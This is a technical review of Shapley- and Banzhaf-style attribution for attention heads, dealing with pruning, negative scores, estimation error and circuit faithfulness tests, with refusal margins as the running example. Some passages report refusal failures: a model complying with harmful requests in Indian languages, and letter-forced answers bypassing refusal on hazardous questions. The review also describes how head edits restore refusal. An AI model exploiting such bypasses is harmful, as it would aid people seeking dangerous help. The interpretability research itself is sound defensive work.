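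Their alternative is to report a component's smallest and largest marginal contributions, along with its contribution to the empty coalition. They tried this with ten heads from the name-picking circuit, running all 1,024 coalitions and leaving the rest of GPT-2 small active. One name-mover raised the margin by 0.153 when added to the empty coalition and by at most 0.191 when added to any coalition, but in the worst case it lowered the margin by 1.214. Another lowered the margin by 0.235 when added to the empty coalition but raised it by 0.783 in the best case. Three of the ten heads slightly lowered the margin when added to the empty coalition but raised it substantially when added to some others.

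Pairs of name-movers also varied, reinforcing each other in some coalitions and substituting for each other in others, and averaging would partly cancel these effects. For safety, the range across coalitions can be more useful than an average because it shows that a head's contribution may reverse. But each extreme comes from a single coalition out of 512, which the deployed model may never resemble. When there are too many heads to run every coalition, a sample may also miss the worst one.

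### Choosing which heads to prune

Accounting for interactions can lead to better decisions about which attention heads to remove. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tested this in *ProxySPEX* on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a 32-layer language model. The players were the heads in three neighbouring layers, the baseline was zero, and the value function was accuracy on multiple-choice questions about American history.

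ProxySPEX runs the model on random coalitions and trains decision trees to predict the results. It then extracts the most important interactions from the trees and uses them to choose which heads to keep. Butler and colleagues compared it with a linear regression that gives each head one fixed contribution, and with the best of 5,000 random choices. They repeated the test in early, middle and late layers, pruning to three sizes each time. The models pruned with ProxySPEX were consistently more accurate on new questions.

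Butler and colleagues didn't compare the method with pruning by Shapley or Banzhaf values. The linear regression is a fairly close substitute for Banzhaf values, which give the best additive fit when all coalitions count equally. However, the regression also shrinks small contributions towards zero, so the result only suggests that scores for individual heads lose information that matters for pruning.

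ProxySPEX works best when a large interaction among several components comes with smaller ones among some of the same components. Butler and colleagues found this pattern among the words and image patches in models' inputs, and in simulations its decision trees did worse without it. The three-bit example has no smaller interactions, so such a method could easily miss a group of heads that cooperated in the same way.

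## What does a negative score mean?

A negative Shapley or Banzhaf value means that adding the component to a coalition lowers the measured quantity on average. The component may suppress the behaviour in the intact model, or it may interfere only when certain other components are missing. The negative sign may also come from the baseline or from sampling noise.

Head C in the three-head example has a Shapley value of −4/3, and removing it from the intact model raises the refusal margin by 2. Removing C after A and B changes nothing, so C opposes refusal only when A or B is producing it.

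### Heads that suppress copying

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found heads like C while studying the circuit GPT-2 small uses to pick names. They used *path patching*, which overwrites a head's output only on its direct route to the model's output. Patching the three name-mover heads lowered the margin between the correct name and the other one, while patching two further heads raised it. These two attend to names as the name-movers do but lower the logit of the name they attend to, so Wang and colleagues called them *negative name movers*. They guessed that such heads limit the penalty for confident mistakes.

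In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied one of the two heads on ordinary web text. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again because it is already in the sentence. The head attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. Deleting everything the head does except this copy suppression preserved 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions. On average the head improves those predictions, so deleting it because of its negative effect on name-picking would make the model slightly worse at predicting text in general.

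Like C's opposition, copy suppression depends on other heads. Ablating the name-movers leaves the negative heads with less to suppress, so they lower the margin by less. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the self-repair on this task to the two negative heads. Part of what looks like backup is therefore reduced opposition from these heads.

A head that suppresses a token can also have a positive score. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) replaced one head at a time with its average output in three models with 160 million to 1 billion parameters, to find the head in each that does most to favour the correct name. In all three, that head attends strongly to the repeated name, which is the wrong answer, and helps by lowering that name's logit. The sign of a score therefore depends on the behaviour measured, and a head that opposes one behaviour may be essential to another.

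### A negative score for a head that helps

Suppose two heads, D and E, affect the refusal margin as follows.

| Active heads | Refusal margin |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| D | −2 |
| E | 2 |
| D and E | 3 |

Head D lowers the margin by 2 when E is off and raises it by 1 when E is on. Its Shapley and Banzhaf values are both (−2 + 1)/2 = −1/2. But removing D from the intact model lowers the margin from 3 to 2, so a developer who deleted D because of its negative score would weaken refusal.

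D's score is negative only because of its effect when E is inactive, a state that the deployed model never enters. If E is active with probability p, D's average contribution is −2(1 − p) + p, which is negative below p = 2/3 and positive above it. Giving more weight to nearly intact networks can therefore reverse the sign. For example, D's score would be +1/4 if we averaged only over values of p from 1/2 to 1.

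### Baselines and noise

The choice of baseline can also make a helpful head look harmful. In the earlier comparison of five baselines, a head that always pushed towards refusal still scored −1 on benign prompts when the baseline was its average output, because it pushed less hard on those prompts than it did on average.

Setting a head to zero can also produce a negative score because of the same rescaling that causes some self-repair. Suppose the correct token's logit is 10, and a head contributes 0.5 of it. Without the head, the logit should fall to 9.5. But if the ablation also shrinks the overall size of the activations by 10%, rescaling raises the logit to 9.5/0.9, about 10.6, and the head gets a negative score. Rushing and Nanda observed such logit increases in Pythia-160M when they zeroed a head whose direct effect was positive. The head was in the last attention layer, and the model's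 attention and neurons work in parallel, so only the rescaling could have caused the increases.

Noise matters most for scores near zero, where it can easily change the sign. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, recomputed scores for the connections in two language models on 10 random resamples of the same prompts. In GPT-2, 9.1% of the connections had a positive score on some samples and a negative one on others, as did 6.5% in Qwen-2.5 on multiple-choice questions. These were gradient-based scores, not Shapley values, but a sampled Shapley value also varies with the choice of prompts, as well as with the choice of coalitions.

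### Removing the heads with negative scores

Held and Yang (2022), in *Shapley Head Pruning*, tested negative scores directly. They suspected that some heads in multilingual models help with particular languages and interfere with others. They fine-tuned XLM-R, a multilingual model with 144 attention heads, on English examples to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each of 15 languages, they computed the heads' Shapley values, using accuracy on 512 examples as the value function and zero as the baseline.

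They took precautions against misleading negative scores. They sampled only coalitions with at least half of the heads active, so the scores described networks closer to the intact one but were no longer exact Shapley values. They removed a head only if the upper end of its confidence interval was below zero. They found the same heads in three separate runs.

Removing these heads, between four and nine per language, raised accuracy on new examples by an average of 1.59 percentage points. Removing equal numbers of random heads lowered it in almost every language. On a second task, labelling parts of speech, removing 18 heads raised accuracy in Chinese from 50.2% to 62.6%. But removing 18 random heads also raised it, to 55.3%, so part of that gain did not depend on which heads were removed.

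Held and Yang also removed heads one at a time, starting with those with the lowest Shapley scores. Accuracy on the sentence task stayed above the full model's for the first six removals. They compared this with a ranking by the size of each head's gradient, which ignores sign and so doesn't distinguish harmful heads from helpful ones. Accuracy under the gradient ranking was as much as 12.2 points lower when a little under half of the model remained, but it was higher once more than 80% of the heads were gone, when neither pruned model was much better than guessing. This reversal is unsurprising because the Shapley estimates left out every coalition with fewer than half of the heads.

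This is good evidence that, on one task and in one language, heads with reliably negative scores can be harmful as a group. The sign of a head's score did not always carry over between languages. One head in the sixth layer had a strongly negative score in 14 languages and a positive one in Swahili. On the parts-of-speech task, no head had a negative score in English, so the English scores did not reveal which heads were harming performance in Chinese.

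### Effects that cancel out

A head with a score near zero can still have large effects on individual prompts. Suppose a head adds 3 to the refusal margin on half of the prompts and subtracts 3 on the rest. Its average effect is zero, so it looks irrelevant, although ablating it would change the margin on every prompt. Shapley and Banzhaf values also have this problem because both are additive, so a head's score for the average margin is the average of its scores on the separate prompts.

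Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP\**, measure this with a *cancellation ratio*. If I(x) is the effect of patching a component on prompt x, the ratio is

$$1-\frac{\left|\sum_x I(x)\right|}{\sum_x |I(x)|}.$$

It is 0 if all the effects have the same sign and 1 if they cancel completely, as they do for this head. Kramár and colleagues found that effects often cancel in the name-picking task, so they ranked components by the average size of their effects instead of the size of their average effect.

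In a real example, McDougall and colleagues found that the head that suppresses copying worsened predictions almost as often as it improved them. Most heads in the last three layers of GPT-2 small had a harmful direct effect on more than a quarter of tokens.

Effects can also cancel within one prompt. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) points out that a component may help at one position in the text and hurt at another, so the two effects can add up to almost nothing. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that such cancellation removed 7–13% of the total size of its connection scores on a task about repeated text. The overall loss is modest, but individual connections could lose much more.

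### Signed, absolute and grouped rankings

The table gives the effects of three hypothetical heads on the refusal margin for two kinds of harmful request.

| Head | Weapons requests | Fraud requests | Signed average | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| G | 3 | −3 | 0 | 3 |
| H | −2 | −2 | −2 | 2 |

The signed average ranks F first and H last. It is useful to a developer deciding which heads to protect during later training, or which to try weakening to strengthen refusal. The average size ranks G first. It is useful for deciding which heads to inspect after an update, since a change to G could alter refusals in either direction. The absolute value of the signed average ranks H first and G last, so a developer using it for inspection would still miss G.

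Separate scores for each kind of request are the best guide to whether an edit does hidden harm. Removing G would strengthen refusals about fraud by 3 and weaken refusals about weapons by the same amount. But group scores can miss this kind of harm if the groups don't match the pattern. If G helped on half of the requests in each group and hurt equally on the other half, both group averages would be zero. Keeping the result for every prompt avoids this problem and needs no extra runs of the model, but noise inflates the average of the absolute values because random errors no longer cancel.

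The choice between signed and absolute rankings also affects which circuit researchers find. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods of finding circuits, measure how much of the full model's behaviour a circuit C recovers:

$$f(C)=\frac{v(C)-v(\varnothing)}{v(N)-v(\varnothing)}.$$

In the three-head example, the circuit of A and B has f = 4/2 = 2, and the circuit of A and C has f = 2/2 = 1. One of the benchmark's measures rewards a high f, which favours A and B, while another rewards an f close to 1, which favours A and C. A and B are the better list of heads that support refusal, but their circuit is a worse model of the whole network because it refuses more strongly than the network does.

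The same thing happens in real models. Nikankin and colleagues tested a standard method that ranks connections by signed score. Its circuits for name-picking in GPT-2 had an average f of about 2.5 across circuit sizes, so a safety test on such a circuit could greatly overstate how strongly the full model shows the same behavior.

Absolute rankings have the opposite weakness, because they can fill a small circuit with strong opposing parts and leave little behaviour for those parts to oppose. For example, C ranks ahead of A and B by the size of its single-ablation effect, but a circuit containing only C has f = 0. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that absolute rankings penalise a method for correctly finding opposing components. Nikankin and colleagues tried reserving a share of each circuit for positive connections. Together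 with a new way of assembling the circuit, this brought f closer to 1 in four of six tests, though most of the improvements were small.

### Weakening the part that holds refusal back

If a component opposes a behaviour, weakening the component should strengthen the behaviour. Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, tried this repair on Sarvam-30B, a model for English and Indian languages that, like Mixtral, is a mixture of experts. It complies with some harmful requests in Indian languages that it refuses in English.

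Kompella and Mahajan used two methods other than Shapley and Banzhaf values. Direct logit attribution measures what each part adds to the logit of a refusal word, and gradient × activation multiplies a part's output by the gradient to estimate its total effect. By both measures, the experts in the last layer pushed towards refusal and the attention in that layer pushed against it. The gradient estimates were +9.5 for the experts and −8.9 for the attention, so a score for the whole layer would have been close to zero.

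They then intervened on each part and counted how many harmful requests that the model had answered it now refused.

| Change in the last layer | Now refused | Perplexity, relative to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the attention output | 54% | 1.09 |
| Cut the attention output to a quarter | 37% | 1.92 |
| Double the experts' output | 50% | 2.16 |
| Triple the output of the expert that all tokens share | 0% | 23.7 |
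| Edit the top eight opposing heads | 3% | 1.01 |
| Ablate the top four opposing heads | 0% | 0.94 |

Halving the attention output was effective, and the model refused only one of 35 benign requests. Doubling the experts' output appears to have worked almost as well, but that result comes from just six requests, and the replies were garbled rather than clear refusals. Editing the heads that the attribution identified as responsible had no effect, since the model refused 3% of these requests with or without the edit.

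The failed head edits could mean that the opposing effect is spread across many heads, or that the attribution identified the wrong heads. The test was also weaker than the others, because most replies reached the length limit before the model had refused or complied. In any case, a negative score for a whole attention layer doesn't guarantee that removing its most negative heads will help.

Weakening the attention to a quarter of its strength produced fewer refusals than halving it. Shapley and Banzhaf values are computed only from cases where each component is fully on or fully ablated, so they could easily miss a repair that works best at half strength.

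In a second model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the gradient method again estimated opposing contributions from attention (−10.2) and the experts (+10.2). Direct logit attribution showed almost no contribution from attention, so a developer using only that method would have missed attention's opposing effect.

Editing heads has worked in other models. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* found that ablating 3% of the attention heads, chosen because they suppressed refusal, reduced harmful replies to below 10%. It did not ablate more heads when generating replies because doing so might have made the text collapse.

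Some heads oppose refusal only because they promote a competing answer. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) studied Llama-3.1-8B on hazardous questions that it usually refuses, but answers when told to reply with the letter of a multiple-choice option. Ablating the 10 heads that did most to produce the letter raised the probability of starting a refusal from under 1% to about 5%, while ablating random heads made little difference. Ablating those 10 heads also cut the probability of the correct letter from about 77% to 65%. The heads would have negative scores for refusal, but deleting them would also damage the model's answers to harmless multiple-choice questions.

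## How much error do the approximations add?

A large network has too many coalitions to run them all, so the published scores are estimates. Even plain sampling takes a lot of compute. For example, an experimenter might want Shapley values for the 1,024 attention heads of a language model, based on its average refusal margin on 500 prompts. Switching the heads on one at a time in one random order takes 1,024 runs per prompt, so 1,000 random orders take about 512 million runs across all the prompts.

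Even then, the noise would be larger than most of the scores. If a head's marginal contribution varies between orders with a standard deviation of 0.5, averaging over 1,000 orders leaves a standard error of 0.5/√1000, or about 0.016. If the whole model adds 5 to the margin, the 1,024 heads average about 0.005 each. A head that scores 0.1 would stand out, but an average head would look the same as one that contributes nothing. The error falls only with the square root of the number of orders, so cutting it to a tenth of the average score would take about a million orders.

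Researchers reduce computation either by estimating the score from fewer runs or by replacing it with a quantity that is easier to calculate. More runs reduce the *sampling error* from the first method, but they don't reduce the error from using a different quantity.

### Sampling random orders

*Permutation sampling* averages each component's marginal contribution over a random sample of orders instead of all of them. Its estimates are correct on average over repeated samples, but the estimates from one small sample can be badly wrong. In the three-head example, if the sample contains only the orders A, B, C and A, C, B, head A gets 4, B gets 0 and C gets −2, although the exact values are 5/3, 5/3 and −4/3. These wrong scores still add up to the correct total of 2 because the changes within any single order always do, so a correct total is no evidence that the individual scores are accurate.

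Running each order backwards as well reduces the error. The orders A, B, C and C, B, A together give estimates of 2, 1 and −1, and every such pair in this example gives estimates within 2/3 of the exact values for all three heads. *Shift-Invariant Attribute Scoring for Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks via Shapley Value* (2025) used a technique of this kind on networks small enough for exact calculation, and the estimated rankings approached the exact ones as the number of orders grew. *IMPACT-VLA* (2026), which scores blocks of input to robot-control models, tested its estimates on simulated games with known answers. The error fell steadily as the number of orders rose from 2 to 512, even when the blocks interacted.

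### The shortcuts in Neuron Shapley

Ghorbani and Zou add two shortcuts to permutation sampling. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Remove the filters from the intact network in a random order, recording the accuracy lost at each step.
2. Once accuracy falls below a threshold, stop and record a contribution of zero for every filter still active.
3. Update each filter's average contribution and the confidence interval around it.
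4. Keep sampling only those filters whose intervals still contain the 100th-highest score, and finish when there are none left.

Step 2 is *early truncation*. Inception-v3 stops working after losing about 10% of its filters, so truncation skips more than 90% of the runs in each order. Step 4 comes from research on *multi-armed bandits*, the problem of finding the best of many slot machines without wasting plays on the bad ones.

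On SqueezeNet, the bandit algorithm needed an average of 8.7% as many samples as plain sampling. Its scores closely matched those from plain sampling, with an R² of 0.975 and a rank correlation of 0.988. This is good evidence that the algorithm adds little error on a network of that size. Ghorbani and Zou don't report the same comparison for Inception-v3, which has nearly six times as many filters.

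Part of the saving reflects how strict the standard was. After t samples, the confidence interval extends on each side of the average by

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)\,\hat\sigma^2}{t}}+\frac{7\ln(2/\delta)}{3(t-1)},$$

where σ̂² is the variance observed so far and δ is the chance that the interval misses the true value. With δ at 5%, the second term alone takes about 86,000 samples to fall to the tolerance of 0.0001, even for a filter whose contribution never varies. The algorithm saves most of that effort by not measuring each filter so precisely. The 5% also applies to one filter at one check, so it doesn't guarantee that the intervals for thousands of filters are all correct at once.

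### What truncation and top-100 lists leave out

Truncation introduces a bias that sampling more orders cannot remove. Ghorbani and Zou give the truncation threshold for Inception-v3 as 20% accuracy in one place and 10% in another. At 20%, up to 20 of the network's 74 percentage points of accuracy are credited to no filter. The lost credit would have gone to filters that help a badly damaged network.

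Truncation can reverse the sign of a score. In the earlier example of heads D and E, the refusal margin is −2 with D alone, 2 with E alone, 3 with both and 0 with neither. Suppose the algorithm treats the model as broken when the margin is negative. If it removes E first, the margin falls to −2, so it stops and records 0 for D instead of −2. If it removes D first, it records 1 for D. Averaging the two orders gives D a truncated score of +1/2, while its exact Shapley value is −1/2.

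In this case the truncated score describes the deployed model better, because D does support refusal there. Truncation ignores the most heavily damaged networks, which is often desirable, but the result is no longer a Shapley value and can change with the threshold.

The algorithm stops sampling a filter once it can tell whether the filter is in the top 100. For a filter outside the top 100, the interval around its estimated score may still include both positive and negative values, so the search may not show whether the filter helps, does nothing or causes harm. A developer looking for harmful filters would have to search for the lowest-scoring ones instead.

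The filters left out can also matter a lot together. If each of the other 17,116 filters in Inception-v3 scored 0.00002, they would account for 34 of the 74 percentage points. The tolerance of 0.0001 is more than twice the average filter's share of about 0.00004.

### Using every run for every component

In permutation sampling, each run helps to score at most two components, the one just switched on and the one that comes next. Regression methods use each run to score all of them. The best known is KernelSHAP, which samples coalitions and looks for fixed contributions, one per component, that add up as closely as possible to each coalition's value. It requires the contributions to match the fully ablated and intact models exactly, and it gives every other coalition S the weight

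$$\frac{1}{|S|\,(n-|S|)\binom{n}{|S|}}.$$

When all coalitions are included, the best-fitting contributions are exactly the Shapley values. As *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) explains, the weights concentrate the sample on very small and very large coalitions, where one player's effect is easiest to see. With 100 components, coalitions of size 1 have about 25 times the total weight of coalitions of size 50.

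Liu and colleagues developed the corresponding method for Banzhaf values, Kernel Banzhaf, which gives all coalitions equal weight. They compared it with two older methods. *Monte Carlo sampling* estimates each player's value from its own separate set of coalitions. *Maximum sample reuse* takes the average value of the sampled coalitions that contain a player and subtracts the average of those that don't. This method uses every run for every player, but the two groups also differ by chance in which other players are active, which adds noise. Kernel Banzhaf uses regression to estimate all the contributions together, so it can allow for those differences.

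The table gives the median error on three of the eight datasets, with 20 coalitions per player. The error is the sum of the squared differences between the estimated and true values, divided by the sum of the squared true values.

| Number of players | Monte Carlo | Maximum sample reuse | Kernel Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.0169 | 0.0512 | 0.0012 |
| 101 | 0.0123 | 0.0547 | 0.0008 |
| 241 | 0.0155 | 0.0553 | 0.0012 |

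An error of 0.0012 means the estimates are typically off by about 3.5% of the overall size of the scores. Monte Carlo sampling with 241 players is typically off by about 12%. Kernel Banzhaf was also the most accurate when Liu and colleagues added a little random noise to each coalition's value, as would happen if an experimenter ran each coalition on only a few prompts.

The players in these tests were the input features of models, mostly decision trees. The guarantee that Liu and colleagues prove for Kernel Banzhaf weakens as players interact more, and attention heads can interact strongly. Kernel Banzhaf could therefore be much less accurate on heads than the table shows for input features.

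### Fitting a simpler model first

More recent methods replace the fixed contributions with a flexible model, such as a set of decision trees, that predicts each coalition's value, and then calculate the exact scores for that predictive model. ProxySPEX, which the earlier pruning experiment used to choose attention heads, works this way. If the predictive model is wrong, its scores are wrong too, and even unlimited sampling may not correct them.

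Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, fix this by estimating scores for the simpler model's prediction errors and adding them to that model's scores. With 40 coalitions per player, their tree-based version had an average squared error 11 times lower than permutation sampling's and 6.5 times lower than KernelSHAP's. For 1,024 heads and 500 prompts, 40 coalitions per head would take about 20 million runs instead of 512 million.

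However, these tests may overstate the method's accuracy. To know the correct scores for datasets with 30 or more features, Witter and colleagues tested it on models made of decision trees, which a tree-based estimator can easily imitate.

The correction can greatly reduce error in practice. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) compared estimators on a crime dataset with 101 features, using about 11,000 coalitions. The mean squared error was 5.3 for an uncorrected simple model, 2.7 for permutation sampling, 0.56 for Witter and colleagues' corrected method and 0.13 for OddSHAP, the paper's own estimator.

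Correcting the scores of pairs and larger groups is harder. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) show in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* that noise in the correction can grow with n^(k−1) for groups of k among n players. With 30 or more players, they recommend the correction only if the number of coalitions evaluated is far above n^(k−1). For groups of three among 1,024 heads, that means far more than a million coalitions. An experimenter who evaluates fewer would have to accept the simpler model's bias.

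### Ablating a small share of the network

COAR, the regression method that Shah and colleagues use, ablates a small random share of the components in each run, such as 5%, and records the model's score for the correct answer minus its highest score for any other answer. With 5% ablated, a component's regression coefficient estimates its contribution when about 95% of the others are active. The coefficient therefore approximates a biased Banzhaf value, which is the height of the component's curve at p = 0.95.

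Shah and colleagues tested whether the coefficients could predict the effects of new random ablations. On ResNet-50, an image network with 22,720 filters, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.65 with the actual results, compared with 0.34 for predictions made by adding up the effects of single ablations. On GPT-2, which has 64,512 components, the correlation was 0.85 when 2.5% of them were ablated.

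This evidence is unusually direct because it compares the scores with interventions on the same network. But a correlation of 0.65 leaves more than half of the variation unexplained, and sampling error probably accounts for only a small part of that. On a smaller image network, using a fifth as many runs lowered the correlation only from 0.70 to 0.65, so extra runs seem to help little. Much of the rest probably comes from interactions between parts, which fixed contributions cannot represent.

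COAR's coefficients depend on the ablation rate used to estimate them. Coefficients from networks with 5% ablated were better at predicting the effects of small ablations, while those from networks with 10% ablated were better for large ones. Even at 5%, 1,136 of ResNet-50's filters are missing, which is far from a single failure.

The signs of COAR's coefficients also need careful interpretation. COAR ablates the same number of components in every run, so adding a constant to every coefficient and adjusting the regression's intercept to match leaves every prediction unchanged. The data can therefore show that one component contributes more than another, but not whether either contribution is positive or negative. The signs depend on which of the equally good solutions the software returns.

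### Gradient shortcuts

A gradient estimates how the output would respond to a tiny change in each component, and one backward pass through the network gives the gradients for all the components at once. *Integrated gradients* turns this into a credit score. For the components of one layer, it moves all their outputs together from their baselines b to their actual values a, and averages the gradients along the way:

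$$(a_i-b_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial v}{\partial a_i}\bigl(b+t(a-b)\bigr)\,dt.$$

Integrated gradients is the continuous counterpart of the Shapley value. The Shapley value averages what a component adds when each of the others is active with probability p, over all p from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients averages the effect of a small increase in the component when all components are at a fraction t of full strength, over all t from 0 to 1. Both methods' scores add up to the same total, but running components at partial strength can have very different effects from turning each one fully on with some probability.

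Suppose head A contributes 1 and head B contributes 2, and the refusal margin is the amount by which their sum exceeds 2, or zero if it doesn't. Either head alone produces no margin and both together produce 1, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2. Integrated gradients gives A 1/3 and B 2/3. As both heads are scaled up together, the margin starts to rise at two thirds of full strength, and from then on B contributes twice as much of the increase as A. Averaging over more steps would make these numbers more precise but wouldn't bring them closer to 1/2.

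Neuron conductance, which Ghorbani and Zou compared with Shapley values, is based on integrated gradients. Shah and colleagues tested it and another score from the same family on three image networks, and both correlated only weakly with the effects of actual ablations.

*Attribution patching* needs even less computation. It multiplies the difference between a component's outputs on two prompts by the gradient on the original prompt. This takes two forward passes and one backward pass for all the components together, so 500 pairs of prompts need 1,000 forward and 500 backward passes. Kramár and colleagues illustrate the appeal of such a shortcut with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. A prompt of 1,024 tokens involves 2.7 billion neuron outputs, and patching each one separately would take 2.7 billion runs.

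Attribution patching approximates the effect of a single patch, not a Shapley or Banzhaf value. Kramár and colleagues identify two reasons it can miss important components.

- **Saturated attention.** Suppose a head gives 99.995% of its attention to one word, and a patch would cut this to 12%. At the starting point the attention barely responds to small changes, so the gradient can predict a fall of only about 0.05 percentage points.
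- **Cancellation.** Suppose a component raises the output by 1 directly and lowers it by 0.95 through later layers, for a true effect of 0.05. If the gradient overestimates the indirect part by 5%, the estimated effect is only 0.0025.

Their improved version, AtP\*, recalculates the attention exactly before using gradients for the rest of the network. It also repeats the estimate, blocking the gradient through a different layer each time, which disrupts the cancellation. They recommend actually patching the highest-ranked components, which removes false positives but not false negatives. To limit false negatives, they patch random groups of the remaining components and calculate how large a missed effect could plausibly be. That calculation assumes that the effects of the patches roughly add up, so interactions can distort it. Because the aim is to find the effects of single patches, overlooking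 a dormant backup whose effect is zero doesn't count as a miss.

### What more computation cannot fix

Fumagalli and colleagues give a precise account of what a Shapley value discards. They split the value of each coalition S into an odd part and an even part:

$$v_{\text{odd}}(S)=\frac{v(S)-v(N\setminus S)}{2},\qquad v_{\text{even}}(S)=\frac{v(S)+v(N\setminus S)}{2}.$$

The Shapley and Banzhaf values depend only on the odd part of a game, because both give mirror-image coalitions equal weight. A game and its dual have the same odd part, so they differ only in the even part. In the earlier two-head models, the even part with one head active is 0 if refusal needs both heads and 1 if either is enough.

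Many good estimators use *paired sampling*, which runs every sampled coalition together with the coalition of all the components it leaves out. *PolySHAP* (2026) proves that pairing gives KernelSHAP the same estimates as a regression that also includes a term for every pair of players. Fumagalli and colleagues explain that pairing improves estimates in general because it separates the even part from the odd part, so the even part no longer disturbs the estimate. This is sensible for estimating a Shapley value, but it filters out the information that distinguishes a necessary head from a replaceable one, which is needed to predict what happens when a head fails.

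Methods that estimate different quantities can therefore disagree even with unlimited computation. For head A in the three-head example, permutation sampling and KernelSHAP would approach 5/3, and Kernel Banzhaf would approach 1.5. A method that estimated the head's curve at p = 0.95, as COAR does, would give about 0.1, and ablating only that head would give 0.

Repeating an estimate with new random coalitions measures only the sampling error. If two runs agree, the ranking is stable, but it may still be wrong for the decision at hand.

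KernelSHAP's samples sometimes already contain the missing information. With 1,024 heads, about 13% of the sampled coalitions have either one active head or all but one. An experimenter who uses paired sampling and keeps the raw results could get, for most heads, both the single-ablation effect and what the head does alone. Kernel Banzhaf would almost never sample such coalitions, so the experimenter would have to run them separately.

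## Where have scores and direct interventions disagreed?

A score and an intervention disagree only if they measure the same thing. Shapley and Banzhaf scores summarize many interventions. For example, *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments* treats a set of experiments, each damaging a different group of a system's parts, as a cooperative game. Comparing a component's score with the effect of removing it therefore compares an average over many experiments with the result of one of them. The two numbers usually differ, and both can be correct, as they were for head A in the three-head example.

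*Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* gives the example of an orchestra. Each string player has a fairly small Shapley value, because the others cover for one who leaves, but the performance suffers badly if the whole section leaves. The scores are consistent with this, since they can add up to a large total for the section. The mistake would be to infer from the small individual scores that the strings don't matter.

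The scores are wrong in a stronger sense if they fail to predict the effect of a particular intervention on the same behaviour, measured against the same baseline. Few experiments test this directly.

### Interventions that contradict one another

Interventions can also give conflicting answers about the same component. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) explains why with two cases from philosophy. In one, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it, so a test that removes one rock at a time finds no cause. In the other, Suzy's rock arrives first, and Billy's would have broken the bottle if hers had missed. Backup heads are like Billy's rock in this second case. Mueller writes that ablation would find Suzy's rock and miss Billy's, but if the backup is perfect, ablation misses both because the bottle breaks either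 way.

In 2024, Mueller knew of backups in language models but of no confirmed case of simultaneous redundant causes in a large one. Later work on GPT-2 small found something close, a name-mover head with a large denoising effect but a much smaller noising effect. Those two effects can't establish whether other heads were already doing the same job or took over after the intervention.

Mueller recommends ablating active components and activating inactive ones, and counting a component as a cause if either intervention changes the behaviour. Both tests can still miss components that matter only in groups, as in the four-head models. Mueller suggests searching over groups in such cases.

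Effects can also disappear along a causal chain. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder caused the ducking and the ducking caused the survival, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. Similarly, ablating one component of a network can change a second, and ablating the second can change the output, while ablating the first leaves the output as it was. Mueller studied a circuit in Pythia-70M that continues numbered lists. The circuit contained a feature that promotes the next number, but no earlier features that explained where this one came from. By measuring effects on this feature instead of on the output, Mueller found earlier features that detect numbers and lists of numbers.

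*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) describes four ways to test a circuit. The table shows each one applied to a proposed circuit containing only head A, in the two-head models.

| Test | Result if A is the whole circuit | Both heads needed | Either head suffices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablate A in the intact model | Refusal stops | Stops | Continues |
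| Restore A in the ablated model | Refusal returns | Stays off | Returns |
| Ablate everything except A | Refusal continues | Stops | Continues |
| Restore everything except A | Refusal stays off | Stays off | Returns |

Head A passes two of the four tests in one model and only the other two in the second model, yet its Shapley and Banzhaf values are 1/2 in both. The second and third tests are equivalent here because both leave only A active. They can differ in a real network, where a restored signal can travel onward through components outside the circuit.

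*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) extends this to larger circuits by treating them as combinations of gates. In an AND gate every connection is necessary, in an OR gate any one is enough, and in an ADDER gate the contributions add up. The smallest circuit that preserves a behaviour needs only one connection from each OR gate, so a developer who protected that circuit would not learn from it which other connections would also be enough.

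Small changes in method can matter as much as the choice of test. In the original experiments, the name-picking circuit in GPT-2 small recovered 87% of the full model's margin between the two names. Miller and colleagues retested it, varying whether they ablated whole heads or single connections, which replacement values they used, and whether they ablated at every position in the text. Some combinations put the figure above 100% and others put it below 0%. Averaging the percentages for individual prompts also gave a much higher figure than dividing the circuit's average margin by the full model's. A Shapley score computed with one of these settings could easily conflict with an ablation that used another.

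Some conflicts disappear once both sides use the same ablation. Miller and colleagues also studied tiny transformers built directly from a known program. Three automatic methods had seemed to miss part of the correct circuit because they used patching or an approximation to it, while the answer key listed the connections that matter under zeroing. With an answer key based on patching, all three methods recovered the circuit perfectly.

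Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, gave Pythia-410M prompts made of repeated letters and measured how changing the letter counts shifted its preference between two words. They chose attention heads based on both how much of the shift disappeared under ablation and how closely patching reproduced it. Compared with heads chosen by a simpler attribution ranking, these heads improved the patching score by 0.083–0.111 in three of four letter orders but lowered the ablation score by 0.018–0.049. The best heads for removing the shift were therefore not quite the best for reproducing it.

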